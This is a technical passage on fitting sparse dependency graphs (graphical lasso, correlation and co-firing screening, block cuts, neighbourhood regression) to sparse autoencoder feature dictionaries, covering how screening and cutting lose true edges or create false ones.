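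Raw data is not necessarily the better choice, however. Bogdan and colleagues also fitted graphs to 124 gene measurements from 210 people, and scored them on how well they fit the data for a given number of edges. The graph from standardised data scored better than the one from raw data. A method that penalises partial correlations directly scored best and found four hubs, whereas the standardised graph had no clear hubs. Nobody knows the true network for these genes, so the hubs are less certain than the difference in fit.

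Nguyen and Basu (2026) explain in *LARGE* why equal variances are not enough. The penalty on an edge depends on its features' partial variances, the variance left in each feature after predicting it from all the others, and standardising does not equalise these. They could differ a great deal in a dictionary. A standardised feature with a near-duplicate at a correlation of 0.95 has a partial variance below 0.1, so its diagonal entry in Θ is above 10. For a given partial correlation, an edge between two such features has an entry in Θ, and therefore a penalty, more than ten times as large as an edge between features that the others cannot predict.

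Nguyen and Basu ran simulations in which partial variances differed twentyfold. Methods with a single λ missed true edges in some parts of a graph, and one of them also added false edges in other parts. Their own method learns a separate penalty for each variable. In simulations of graphs with hubs, using 300 variables and 500 samples, it ranked a true edge above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 76% for a single λ chosen by cross-validation. They did not simulate more than 300 variables. The component theorem would still apply if the penalties were known in advance, but the method learns them during the fit, so a program cannot use them to find the blocks first.

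Exact screening also fails when the penalty is on partial correlations. Bogdan and colleagues describe two standardised variables with a correlation of about 0.91 and a penalty of λ = 1. The graphical lasso would put no edge between them, because 0.91 is below λ. With the penalty on the partial correlation, there are two equally good solutions, one with no edge and one with an edge of 0.85.

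## What is lost when candidate edges are chosen by correlation or co-firing?

Choosing candidate edges by a quickly computed score makes it feasible to estimate a dependency graph at almost any λ, but it deletes true edges between features that have little or no marginal correlation. Exact screening is proven to remove only pairs that would have no edge in the fitted graph, while heuristic screening has no such proof. The edges most likely to be lost are between features that never fire together, including a general feature and the specific feature that has absorbed part of its role.

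### Scoring, shortlisting and fitting

A program first scores every pair of features. For each feature, it keeps the k highest-scoring partners, or all those above a cutoff. It then fits only these shortlisted pairs and sets every other entry of Θ to zero. With 131,072 features and k = 100, the shortlist has at most 13 million pairs, or 0.15% of the total.

The most common score is the correlation between two features' activations. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* instead screens by support, the tokens on which features fire. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides co-firing counts by how often the features fire and then applies a cutoff. Another score, the cosine similarity between decoder directions, needs no text. Neuronpedia lists the closest features by this measure on each feature's page.

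These scores can rank the same pair very differently. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) compared about 6.6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small on four of them: correlation, Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does), and two shares, one for each feature, of its firings on which the other also fires. The earlier "labrador" and "dog" pair has a correlation of 0.1 and a Jaccard similarity of only 0.01, but "dog" fires on 100% of the "labrador" tokens.

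A limit of k partners also favours near-duplicates. If the eleven San Francisco features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary all correlated strongly with one another, a limit of ten would leave no room in their lists for features about any other topic. Similarly, a general feature with 1,000 specific children can list only k of them, although the others may still list it. Winnicki and colleagues keep each feature's strongest neighbours and then make the graph symmetric. The general feature can keep all its children if a pair is kept when either feature lists the other, but at most k if both must do so.

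Scoring every pair takes a long time in a large dictionary. Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Hub discovery in partial correlation graphical models*, avoid most of this work by turning correlations into distances. If each feature's column of activations is shifted to a mean of zero and scaled to length one, the distance between columns uᵢ and uⱼ depends only on their correlation rᵢⱼ:

‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = 2(1 − rᵢⱼ)

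Two features with a correlation of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, while uncorrelated features are 1.41 apart. Approximate nearest-neighbour software can find the close pairs while computing only a small fraction of the distances, though it sometimes misses one. Hero and Rajaratnam cite a demonstration on more than a billion variables. Negatively correlated features are the farthest apart, so finding them takes a second search using −uᵢ. Even then, a pair with a correlation of −0.001 has a distance of 1.4135, compared with 1.4142 for uncorrelated features, and no approximate search will reliably find it.

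### What the guarantees assume

The theory of these screens comes from regression. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, rank variables by their correlation with a response and keep fewer variables than there are samples. They prove that this method has the sure screening property: the probability of keeping every variable that matters approaches one as the sample grows. The proof assumes that each of these variables has a large enough covariance with the response, relative to its coefficient. Fan and Lv note that this assumption rules out variables that matter jointly with others but are uncorrelated with the response on their own.

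Luo, Song and Witten (2014), in *Sure Screening for Gaussian Graphical Models*, extend the result to graphs. Their method keeps every pair whose sample correlation exceeds a cutoff, which takes about p² operations instead of p³. It keeps all true edges with high probability if every pair with an edge also has a correlation of at least

C × n^(−κ), with C > 0 and 0 < κ < 1/2

and the cutoff is two-thirds of that value. The required correlation shrinks as n grows, so more data lets weaker edges through, but an edge with a correlation of zero never qualifies. Researchers also can't check the assumption from the correlations alone, because they would need to know where the edges are.

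Correlation screening is more likely to miss a feature's weak neighbours when the feature also has a strong one. *ExSIS* (2017) shows that the success of correlation screening in regression depends on the smallest nonzero coefficient divided by the norm of the coefficient vector. When a feature has a near-duplicate, regressing it on the other features gives the near-duplicate a very large coefficient, which makes this ratio small.

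### Why the cutoff can't simply be lower

A lower cutoff keeps more true edges, but below a certain point chance correlations flood the shortlist. Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Large Scale Correlation Screening*, derive that point:

ρc = √(1 − c(p − 1)^(−2/(n − 4)))

Here c depends on n and on how the variables are related. As the cutoff falls below ρc, the number of variables with at least one apparent partner rises abruptly towards p, even if all the variables are independent. For 500 independent variables, ρc is 0.96 with 10 samples, 0.56 with 50 and 0.20 with 500. For 131,072 independent features, the same formula gives a ρc of about 0.06 with 10,000 tokens, 0.006 with a million and 0.0002 with a billion.

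*Large-Scale Correlation Screening under Dependence for Brain Functional Connectivity Network Inference* (2023) notes that the expected number of discoveries is hard to compute when variables are dependent, as real features are. Sparse activations can also produce chance correlations far above the cutoff of 0.006. In a million tokens, a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires about ten times. If two such features share a single firing, their correlation is about 0.1. In a dictionary of 131,072 features this rare, about 860,000 pairs would share a firing by chance.

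Requiring at least three shared firings would remove nearly all of these false candidates, which is a good reason to screen by support. But the rule also excludes every pair that never fires together.

### A true edge with zero correlation

Suppose three features have a precision matrix with ones on the diagonal, Θ₁₃ = Θ₂₃ = 0.5 and Θ₁₂ = 0.25. Inverting it gives these correlations:

| Pair | Entry of Θ | Correlation | Partial correlation |
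|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 2–3 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| 1–2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The covariance of features 1 and 2 is proportional to Θ₁₃Θ₂₃ − Θ₁₂Θ₃₃, which is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Both features tend to be low when feature 3 is high, which gives them an indirect correlation of +0.2, but their negative direct link cancels it exactly. Any correlation screen deletes this edge, and more data makes the deletion more certain because the true correlation is zero.

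Exact screening would avoid this mistake because, at any λ below 0.447, features 1 and 2 are both linked to feature 3, which puts all three in the same block. If the diagonal is unpenalised, the graphical lasso then finds the edge between 1 and 2 once λ is below about 0.11.

Exact cancellation is rare, but feature hierarchies come very close to it. Suppose "dog" fires on one token in a thousand, and "labrador" and "poodle" each fire on a fifth of those tokens and never together. The two breeds have a correlation of only −0.0002, but each has a correlation of 0.447 with "dog". With "dog" held fixed, their partial correlation is −0.25, because on tokens where "dog" fires, one breed firing rules out the other. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* argues that feature families usually have this form, in which children fire alongside their parent but rarely with each other.

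It is debatable whether researchers should want this edge. The correlations in the table would also arise if features 1 and 2 were independent causes that each reduced feature 3. Holding a common effect fixed creates a link between its causes, which epidemiologists call collider bias. Wu and Viallon (2026) recommend screening for this reason in *Considering causality in the construction of molecular signatures of lifestyle exposures*. They study which molecules in the body are affected by an exposure such as diet. They prove that in large samples, a lasso on all the molecules can select some that the exposure doesn't affect, and that screening beforehand removes these. In their simulations, however, screening also missed more of the molecules the exposure does affect.

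Their argument relies on knowing that the exposure affects the molecules and not the reverse. Features in one dictionary have no such order, so a screen can't separate links created by conditioning from other links with near-zero correlation. A researcher who screens by correlation gets a correlation graph with some of its indirect links removed. *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, a LessWrong post that screens by correlation before fitting, describes its graph in much the same way.

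### Features that never fire together

Two mutually exclusive features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens have a correlation of only about −0.001, so the pair falls far from the top of any list ranked by correlation. A co-firing screen also misses the pair because their co-firing count is zero. Yet a billion tokens are more than enough to establish the exclusion, so screening loses an edge that was detectable in the data.

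In principle, a program could look for missing co-firings directly by listing all feature pairs expected to fire together at least, say, 23 times by chance and checking which never did. This works only for fairly common features, and it still requires going through a very large number of pairs.

If two exclusive features have no neighbours in common, their partial correlation is also about −0.001. Deleting the edge between them barely worsens predictions of their activations, but it hides the exclusion from a researcher looking for it.

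Absorption makes a relationship that is easy to find hard to detect. Cao and colleagues give the example of a feature for female names that stays off on "Lily" because a separate feature covers that name. Suppose the general feature fires on one token in a thousand and the "Lily" feature on one in 100,000. Without absorption, the two would fire together 10,000 times in a billion tokens and have a correlation of 0.1. With complete absorption, they never fire together and their correlation is about −0.0001. Independent features with these rates would fire together on only about ten tokens, so a billion tokens are barely enough to show that zero is unusual.

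In real dictionaries, absorption is usually spread over many features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 SAEs, each accounting for only about 1% of the tokens that the general feature missed. It also found that the absorbing feature's concept usually overlaps with the general one rather than being a true child of it, and that the SAE uses the more specific feature on the tokens they share. So even a screen designed to find missing co-firings would have to detect many weak exclusions rather than a single strong one.

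Absorption leaves some trace in decoder directions. In the toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the child feature learned the sum of its own direction and its parent's, which gives it a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the parent. The trace was much fainter in Gemma 2 2B, where the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction. This was about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly. A shortlist based on cosine similarity might include such a pair, but the fit would give it only a tiny negative edge. Cosine similarity is therefore more useful as a separate test for absorption than as a screen for candidate edges.

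### How a missing neighbour changes other edges

Deleting an edge also changes the remaining edges, because the fit can no longer adjust for the missing neighbour. If the screen deletes the edge between features 1 and 2 in the three-feature example, the best fit puts the other two partial correlations at −0.41 instead of −0.50. The fitted model also implies a correlation of 0.2 between features 1 and 2, although they are uncorrelated in the data.

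Leaving a neighbour out of the candidates can also create false edges, just as a feature the SAE never learned can. If an approximate search for the Golden Gate Bridge feature's neighbours misses San Francisco but returns start-ups, the fit produces the same false edge between the bridge and start-ups as before. Here, though, the missing feature is in the dictionary, so a researcher can find and correct the error.

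### How many true edges survive

Luo and colleagues measured the losses in simulations where they knew the true graph. They generated 200 variables with three kinds of graph: sparse random edges, ten densely connected groups, and a band in which each variable connects to its nearest neighbours. They chose cutoffs intended to pass a fixed share of the pairs without an edge. The ranges below cover all three kinds of graph.

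| Share of non-edges let through (target) | True edges lost, 100 samples | True edges lost, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 73–87% | 28–40% |
| 1% | 54–69% | 18–27% |
| 10% | 36–49% | 12–17% |
| 50% | 15–21% | 5–7% |

The screen lost at least one true edge in 21, even when it had 1,000 samples and let through half of the non-edges. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, letting through just 1% of non-edges would leave about 86 million pairs to fit.

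These figures overstate the loss caused by screening itself. Many of the simulated edges were close to zero, and any method would miss some of those. When Luo and colleagues compared their screen with the graphical lasso and neighbourhood regression on 50 samples, all three performed about equally well. With so few samples, noise causes more missed edges than cancellation does. A dictionary sampled over a billion tokens has much less noise, at least for common features, so cancellation and exclusion should account for a larger share of the loss.

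They also tested real data on 1,778 genes from 90 people, whom they split into two halves. Edges found only by the screen in one half reappeared in the other half more often than edges found only by the graphical lasso. This shows that the screen's edges are stable, but a correlation caused by a third gene would reappear just as reliably.

None of these tests used feature dictionaries, but *SynthSAEBench* (2026) could support one that does. This benchmark for SAEs has 16,384 known features, of which 10,880 form 128 trees whose siblings are always mutually exclusive. The trees contain about 16,000 sibling pairs, so a researcher could count how many of those pairs each screen keeps.

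### Repairing the shortlist

Fan and Lv propose screening repeatedly. After fitting a feature to its first shortlist, the program computes the residual, the part of the feature's activation that the chosen neighbours don't predict. It then screens the remaining features by their correlation with the residual, adds the best ones and repeats. In the three-feature example, the first round for feature 1 finds only feature 3. Once the program subtracts feature 3's prediction of feature 1, the residual has a correlation of −0.22 with feature 2, so the second round finds the missing edge. The same happens with "labrador" and "poodle" after the program accounts for "dog".

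Fan and Lv tested correlation screening on 1,000 variables, four of which determined the response. They constructed one of the four to have no correlation with the response. Plain screening never kept all four in 200 simulated data sets at any of three sample sizes, while the iterative version always did. A lasso limited to about as many variables also failed every time, so fitting all the variables jointly does not guarantee success when there are few samples.

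The extra rounds take fairly little computation for a dictionary, because the program needs only the covariance rows of a feature and its current neighbours. But a new candidate can stand out only if it is related to one of those neighbours, so iteration helps with siblings but not with exclusive features that have no neighbours in common.

*Regularization after retention in ultrahigh dimensional linear regression models* (2013) noted that the iterative method had no proven guarantee. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, prove one for a different sequential method, which adds variables according to what they contribute alongside those already chosen. Running one step of this method for every feature in a full dictionary would require scoring about 17 billion combinations, each with its own pass over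 the sampled tokens. The method is therefore practical only for shortlists produced by a faster one.

Another option is to screen on an estimate of Θ instead of correlations. *Innovated scalable efficient estimation in ultra-large Gaussian graphical models* (2016) does this and proves that the resulting candidate sets contain all true neighbours with high probability, provided the initial estimate already includes every true edge. Hero and Rajaratnam compute rough partial correlations from a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when there are fewer samples than variables. This is fast, but it helps little when features far outnumber tokens and are mostly unrelated, because the rough partial correlations are then close to the raw correlations.

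The most reliable repair is to check that, for every pair the screen excluded, the covariance implied by the fit is within λ of the observed covariance, as the exact solution requires. At λ = 0.05, the three-feature fit without the edge between 1 and 2 implies a covariance of 0.16 for that pair, but the observed covariance is zero. The gap exceeds λ, so the program adds the pair and fits again. Once every excluded pair passes, the graph is exactly the one the graphical lasso would have produced without screening, however poor the original shortlist was. Each round requires computing the implied covariance of every excluded pair, one row at a time if the full matrix doesn't fit in memory. For a million features, that is about 500 billion pairs.

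## What happens to the edges when a connected graph is cut into blocks?

Cutting a connected graph into blocks deletes every edge between blocks and creates false edges within blocks, between features that share a neighbour on the other side of a cut. A global solver that starts from the block solutions corrects both errors, but they remain if the block solutions are the final answer. Mazumder and Hastie proved that a cut causes no errors only when no covariance between blocks exceeds λ, so a giant block that remains at the chosen λ can't be cut without error.

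### Blocks as a starting point

*A Divide-and-Conquer Procedure for Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation* (Hsieh, Dhillon and colleagues, 2012) divides the variables into clusters, fits a graphical lasso to each, and combines the solutions in one matrix with zeros between the clusters. A solver for the whole problem then starts from that matrix. Because the problem has only one minimum, the final graph doesn't depend on the choice of clusters, and a poor choice only makes the solver take longer.

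To save time, the block solution should be close to the full one. Hsieh and colleagues show that it is the exact solution to a slightly different graphical lasso, in which the penalty on each pair between clusters is |Sij| whenever that is larger than λ. They collect the differences in a matrix E, which is zero within clusters and has these entries between them:

Eij = max(|Sij| − λ, 0)

If E is small enough, the distance between the two solutions is at most a constant times the size of E. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries, and the size of E is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The constant is proportional to p and grows as either solution approaches a matrix with no inverse.

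The clustering step is therefore designed to keep E small. It weights each pair of variables by the square of its excess over λ. For each cluster, it divides the weight of the pairs that cross the cluster's boundary by the total weight of its members' pairs, then searches for the partition that minimizes the sum of these ratios. The division discourages very small clusters, which single linkage tends to produce. Finding a good partition takes at most about p³ operations, no more than one iteration of most solvers.

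Hsieh and colleagues summed the squares of the off-diagonal entries of the full solution Θ and measured what share of that sum came from entries inside the clusters. They tried two penalties on each data set.

| Data | Variables | Larger λ | Smaller λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in leukaemia | 1,255 | 91% | 84% |
| Stock prices | 3,724 | 96% | 87% |
| Daily temperatures | 10,512 | 87% | 65% |
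| Synthetic groups | 20,000 | 98% | 93% |

Random clusters captured about 25%. At the smaller λ for the temperatures, even clusters computed from the finished solution captured only 71%, so any choice of clusters would probably have lost a lot. These percentages use squared edge values, which give weak edges very little weight. If bridge edges are weaker than the rest, the share of edges lost is larger than the percentages imply.

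On the temperature data, the full solver took more than 10 hours from its usual starting point and one hour when it started from the block solution. Exact screening saved little time on any of the four data sets, because each had a giant block.

The last step still needs a solver that can handle every feature at once. *BIG & QUIC* (Hsieh, Sustik and colleagues) describes one for a million variables. It uses clusters only to avoid repeating calculations, so the clusters do not change its answer. A researcher without such a solver has to keep the block solutions as they are.

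### What a block fitted alone estimates

Let A be the features in one block and B all the others. The true precision matrix then has four parts: ΘAA within the block, ΘBB outside it, and ΘAB and its transpose ΘBA between the two. Since Θ multiplied by the covariance matrix Σ gives the identity matrix, two of the resulting equations are:

ΘAA ΣAA + ΘAB ΣBA = I

ΘBA ΣAA + ΘBB ΣBA = 0

Solving the second for ΣBA and substituting it into the first gives:

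(ΣAA)⁻¹ = ΘAA − ΘAB ΘBB⁻¹ ΘBA

The right-hand side is called a Schur complement. A fit to block A alone uses only the covariances in ΣAA, so even with unlimited data and no penalty, it estimates this matrix instead of ΘAA. The result omits the bridge edges in ΘAB, but they still affect it through the second term. Two features in A can get a false edge if they share a neighbour in B, or if they have neighbours in B that are connected by a path within B.

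Suppose a hub in B has an entry of −0.4 in Θ with each of three features in A, every diagonal entry is 1, and the three features have no edges with one another. The second term subtracts 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 from every entry for the three features, so their diagonal entries fall to 0.84 and the entries between them become −0.16. The cut therefore removes the hub's three true edges, each with a partial correlation of 0.40, and creates a false edge between each pair of features, with a partial correlation of 0.16/0.84, or about 0.19.

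The number of false edges grows quickly with the number of neighbours a left-out feature has in the block. A hub outside the block with entries of −0.3 for ten features inside it replaces ten true edges with 45 false ones of about 0.10. Several weak shared neighbours can also together produce a noticeable false edge. If two features in the block each have entries of −0.1 with the same ten outside features, and those ten have no edges with one another, the pair gets a false partial correlation of 0.11.

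The second term can also cancel true edges. In the earlier example, "labrador" and "poodle" have a partial correlation of −0.25 when "dog" is held fixed. If "dog" is in another block, this shrinks to −0.0002, and the exclusion between the two breeds disappears from the graph even though both are in the same block.

However, false edges can form only between features that have bridge edges of their own. If a feature in A has no neighbour in B, its row in the second term is zero, so the unpenalised fit recovers its entries in Θ exactly. Features with bridge edges can be rare. When Hsieh, Sustik and colleagues divided brain-scan data with 228,483 variables into 20 blocks, at most 8,697 variables had neighbours in another block. Their solution was very sparse, and a smaller λ would usually give more such variables.

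### When the penalty hides the false edges

The graphical lasso removes some of these false edges, but only at a fairly large λ. With standardised features and unlimited data, the hub in the three-feature example has a correlation of 0.485 with each of the other features, and those features have a correlation of 0.485², or 0.235, with one another. The table compares a fit to all four features with a fit to the three alone. Neither fit penalises the diagonal.

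| λ | Hub edges, full fit | Edges among the three, full fit | Edges among the three, fitted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Below λ = 0.235, the cut deletes true edges and creates false ones. Between 0.235 and 0.485, it only deletes true edges. Above 0.485, it changes nothing, because the full fit has no edges either.

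Two features that are related only through an outside neighbour have a correlation equal to the product of their correlations with it. If both of those correlations are 0.1, the product is 0.01 and a modest penalty hides the false edge, but if both are 0.9, the product is 0.81 and almost no usable penalty is large enough. Hiding the false edges around the hub with ten neighbours also takes a large λ, about 0.47, even though they are only half as strong as those in the table. Ten features that share one strong influence correlate substantially with one another, but the partial correlation between any two is small because the other eight account for most of the relationship.

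The bound from Hsieh and colleagues doesn't help much in judging this damage. For the three-feature cut at λ = 0.1, the bound on the distance between the block and full solutions is about 240, but the actual distance is about 1.3. The bound also applies only to the total error, so it doesn't distinguish a few missing edges from many weak false ones.

### Choosing blocks as the final answer

The cluster graphical lasso of Tan and colleagues keeps the block solutions, which amounts to an infinite penalty on edges between clusters. They tested it on 100 variables in two equal groups, with edges between about 60% of the pairs in each group. When there were no edges between the groups, it found more true edges than the ordinary graphical lasso for the same number of false ones. It also did better when 2.5% of the pairs between groups had an edge, but the graphical lasso's relative performance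 improved at 10%.

The first of those rates gives about 63 bridge edges, compared with roughly 1,470 edges within the groups. With the correct two clusters, the method cannot find any of the bridge edges, but it still had the better overall score because they were only 4% of the edges. An overall accuracy score is therefore a poor test of whether the graph shows connections between topics.

Tan and colleagues also fitted a graph to 452 stocks in ten clusters and reported that makers of everyday goods were mostly independent of other sectors, given all the other stocks. But the method allows no edges between clusters, so it imposes that independence wherever a cluster boundary follows a sector boundary.

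Which edges go missing can also depend on the clustering method. Tan and colleagues used average linkage, which merges the two groups with the highest average correlation between them, and complete linkage, which merges the two groups whose least correlated pair has the highest correlation. *Stable network inference in high-dimensional graphical model using single-linkage* (2024) shows that both are unstable, because small changes in the correlations can produce very different clusters, and that single linkage does not have this problem. With an unstable method, two samples of text from the same model could produce different cuts and so different missing edges.

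Devijver and Gallopin (2015), in *Block-diagonal covariance selection for high-dimensional Gaussian graphical models*, keep single linkage but choose the cutoff for the blocks separately from λ. They threshold S at every possible level and score each resulting partition by:

−(log-likelihood)/n + κD/n

D is the number of pairs inside blocks, and κ is a constant that they set from the data. They then fit a graphical lasso in each block with its own penalty. In simulations with 100 variables, 70 samples and 15 truly separate blocks, this method recovered the blocks better than average linkage did, even though they gave average linkage the correct number of blocks. Its graphs were also more accurate than those from the ordinary and cluster graphical lassos.

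They note that their theory guarantees a good estimate of the data's overall distribution, but not of the graph's edges. On data for 200 genes from 69 people, the method split the genes into 150 blocks, 140 of them single genes. That left only 283 of the 19,900 gene pairs as possible edges. With so few samples, most of the excluded pairs might have been impossible to estimate anyway.

A feature dictionary has far more samples, so the criterion would merge most of it into one giant block. Joining two isolated features with a correlation of r improves the first term by about r²/2 and adds κ/n to the second. With a billion tokens and κ = 1, the merge is worthwhile for any correlation above about 0.00005. The criterion allows such large blocks because it is designed to avoid fitting noise, not to save computation.

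### Restoring bridge edges with a formula

Wang, Ying and Palomar (2023), in *Learning Large-Scale MTP2 Gaussian Graphical Models via Bridge-Block Decomposition*, cut a connected graph without losing any edges, provided the graph has bridges. They define a link as a pair with covariance above λ, and a bridge as a link whose removal would split a component in two. This condition is much stricter than joining two blocks, because a bridge must be the only route between its two sides.

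Their method removes all the bridges, fits each remaining block separately, and then computes the bridge entries directly. For standardised features with an unpenalised diagonal, a bridge with correlation Sij gets:

Θij = −T / (1 − T²), where T = Sij − λ

Each bridge also adds T²/(1 − T²) to the diagonal entries of its two features. In the earlier chain of six features, which formed one block at λ = 0.25, every link is a bridge, so the formula gives the whole solution without a solver.

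The method also avoids the false edges in the hub example. At λ = 0.3, the three hub links are bridges, and the formula reproduces the full fit. At λ = 0.1, the three features are also linked to one another, so every hub link lies on a cycle and none is a bridge. The method therefore keeps all four features in one block.

Wang and colleagues prove that the result is exact if Θ has no positive off-diagonal entries, meaning no pair has a negative partial correlation, and they constrain the fit to meet this condition. For the ordinary graphical lasso, the result is exact only if the covariance it implies for each pair in different blocks is within λ of the observed covariance, which they say is usually hard to verify.

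Sibling features can break that condition. At λ = 0.1, "labrador" and "poodle" each have a link to "dog" but not to each other, so both links are bridges. The formula implies a correlation of 0.12 between the breeds, but the observed value is almost zero. The gap exceeds λ, so the result is not the graphical lasso solution. It lacks the negative edge that represents the exclusion between the breeds. Forbidding negative partial correlations makes the formula exact again, but only by ruling out that edge and every other sign of exclusion or absorption.

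Where bridges are common, finding them saves a great deal of time. On simulated graphs with 20,000 variables, existing solvers did not finish within 10,000 seconds, while finding all the bridges took about two seconds and made the problem solvable. On satellite data with 24,000 pixels, the method made the solvers at least a thousand times faster. The assumption suited those data. When Wang and colleagues fitted an ordinary graphical lasso to one sample, about 90% of the edges were positive. In a dictionary, bridges should be much rarer at small λ, because two topics joined by even two separate links often have no bridge between them.

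For dense graphs, Wang and colleagues suggest choosing clusters by another method and applying the same formula to every link between clusters. They offer the result as a starting point for a solver or as an approximate answer. Without a solver, the formula restores the three hub edges at λ = 0.1 but leaves false edges of about 0.10 among the other features. It also adds an edge for every indirect link between clusters whose covariance exceeds λ.

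### Overlapping blocks

Another repair follows from the Schur complement. Before fitting a block, a program can add a margin of likely neighbours from other blocks. It then fits the enlarged block and keeps only the original members' rows. If the enlarged block contains all of a member's neighbours, an unpenalised fit with unlimited data recovers that member's row exactly. The false edges move to pairs of margin features, whose rows the program discards.

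In the hub example, a margin containing only the hub restores the three true edges and removes the three false ones. A general feature with children in many blocks can be included in every margin, because it adds just one feature to each block, and its edges can be read from the children's rows. But the program has to pick the likely neighbours before fitting. If it uses correlations, it will miss the same neighbours as a correlation screen, including exclusive siblings.

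Neuroscientists face a harder version of this problem when they record overlapping groups of neurons at different times and never observe some pairs together. In *Graph quilting*, Vinci, Dasarathy and Allen (2019) fit one precision matrix to all the groups and set the entry for every unobserved pair to zero. If the unobserved pairs have no edges, the covariances of the observed pairs determine Θ exactly. If they have weak edges, the other entries change only slightly, and a threshold can remove the resulting false edges. Under further conditions, Vinci and colleagues can use these changes to list candidate pairs that include all the missing edges. A researcher with a feature dictionary can compute any missing covariance from the stored activations and so check directly whether an excluded pair needs an edge.

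Other methods replace the cut with a heavier penalty between blocks. Marlin, Schmidt and Murphy (2012), in *Group Sparse Priors for Covariance Estimation*, found that learning the blocks from the data worked better than fixing them in advance on motion-capture and financial data, and that both worked better than using no blocks. Hosseini and Lee (2016), in *Learning Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models with Overlapping Blocks*, object that a heavier penalty makes it harder to detect variables that belong to several blocks. Their method gives each variable a list of membership scores, Zi, and sets the penalty for each pair to:

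λ(1 − Zi · Zj)

Two variables with similar memberships get a lighter penalty, even if each also belongs to other blocks. The method alternates between fitting the graph and updating the membership scores. On simulated data with 400 or 800 variables and 100 samples, it recovered the graph better than four competitors, including the cluster graphical lasso. But every round fits all the variables together, so the method doesn't make a large dictionary any easier to handle.

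### Cutting a feature dictionary

None of these experiments used feature dictionaries. The effects in the table below follow from the Schur complement and the kinds of edge that dictionaries contain, but they still need to be measured.

| Cut | Edges most at risk | Likely errors inside blocks |
|---|---|---|
| By layer | Edges between versions of a concept in different layers | Links through another layer's features look direct |
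| By topic | Bridge edges between topics | False edges between features that share a general feature outside the block |
| By frequency | Parent and child edges | False edges between some siblings and missing exclusions between others |
| By decoder cluster | Edges between features with dissimilar directions | False edges between features that fire with the same outside feature |

Cutting the graph by frequency suits the different sample sizes that common and rare features need, but it separates parents from their children. Without "dog" in their block, "labrador" and "poodle", which are mutually exclusive, lose their true edge, as shown above. Two other children of "dog" that fire as often as these two, but independently of each other whenever "dog" fires, have no true edge and get a false one of 0.20.

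Topic blocks have a similar problem with features for grammar, formatting or writing style, which are useful in every topic. If a feature for textbook style is in the biology block, features in the physics block that depend on it can get false edges with one another. Copying such general features into every block's margin would remove those edges and requires only a list of features that fire across many topics.

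Decoder clusters should keep most near-duplicates together, since their directions are usually similar. But they are likely to separate features that combine into a fact, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". They may also separate a general feature from one that absorbs part of its role, since the two directions can be as dissimilar as those for "starts with S" and "short". This would delete the negative edge between them.

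Cutting by layer is different because each layer has its own dictionary, and a researcher may want only the relationships within it. Adding the other layers would hold more features fixed, but many of these could be near-copies of features already in the block, and would weaken those features' edges just as near-duplicates within one dictionary do. Cutting by layer therefore leaves these edges stronger than they are in the joint graph, which is an error if the joint graph is the target, but the stronger edges are a better guide to how closely the concepts are related.

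Researchers could measure these effects on the smallest published dictionaries. A covariance matrix for 16,384 features takes only about 1 GB, so they could fit the whole graph, refit it with each kind of cut, and count the edges that disappear or appear.

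## What does neighbourhood regression give up for its speed?

Neighbourhood regression runs p separate regressions, each predicting one feature from all the others, instead of estimating the whole matrix Θ at once. It gives up a symmetric, positive-definite estimate of Θ and comparable edge weights. Near-duplicate features can also make it drop a concept's edges to everything else. In return, the regressions can be split across machines at any λ, even when the graph has a giant block, and the method avoids some false edges that the graphical lasso adds.

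### One regression per feature

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, start from a fact about linear prediction. In the best prediction of feature i from all the others, the coefficient on feature j is

βij = −Θij / Θii

so it is zero exactly when i and j have no edge. They estimate the coefficients with a lasso. For each feature i, a program minimises

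(1/2n) Σₜ (xₜᵢ − Σⱼ βij xₜⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βij|

where xₜᵢ is the standardised activation of feature i on token t. The features with nonzero coefficients are i's estimated neighbours.

In the earlier chain, the bridge feature, A, and the start-up feature, C, are related only through the San Francisco feature, B. Without a penalty, the regression for A gives B a coefficient of 0.5 and C a coefficient of zero. The regression for B gives A and C coefficients of 0.4 each.

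Every pair of variables appears in two regressions, and with real data the two can disagree. The AND rule keeps an edge only if both coefficients are nonzero, while the OR rule needs just one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann compared the rules on a simulated graph with 1,000 variables, 1,747 edges and 600 samples, adjusting the penalties so that both gave the same number of edges. Each estimated graph had 1,109 true edges and two false ones, but 202 of the true edges in each were missing from the other. The simulated graph was easy to recover because no variable had more than four neighbours and all the true edges were equally strong.

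### What one regression costs

The regressions share only the covariance matrix S, which never changes, so separate machines can fit them without communicating. The original graphical lasso algorithm also fits a lasso for each variable in turn, but Friedman and colleagues explain that it uses W, the current estimate of the covariance matrix, instead of S. Each fit changes W, so the next one has to wait for it. On a single processor, this made the graphical lasso only about three times slower than neighbourhood regression for up to 400 variables. For a large dictionary, not having to store W is a bigger advantage than this difference in speed.

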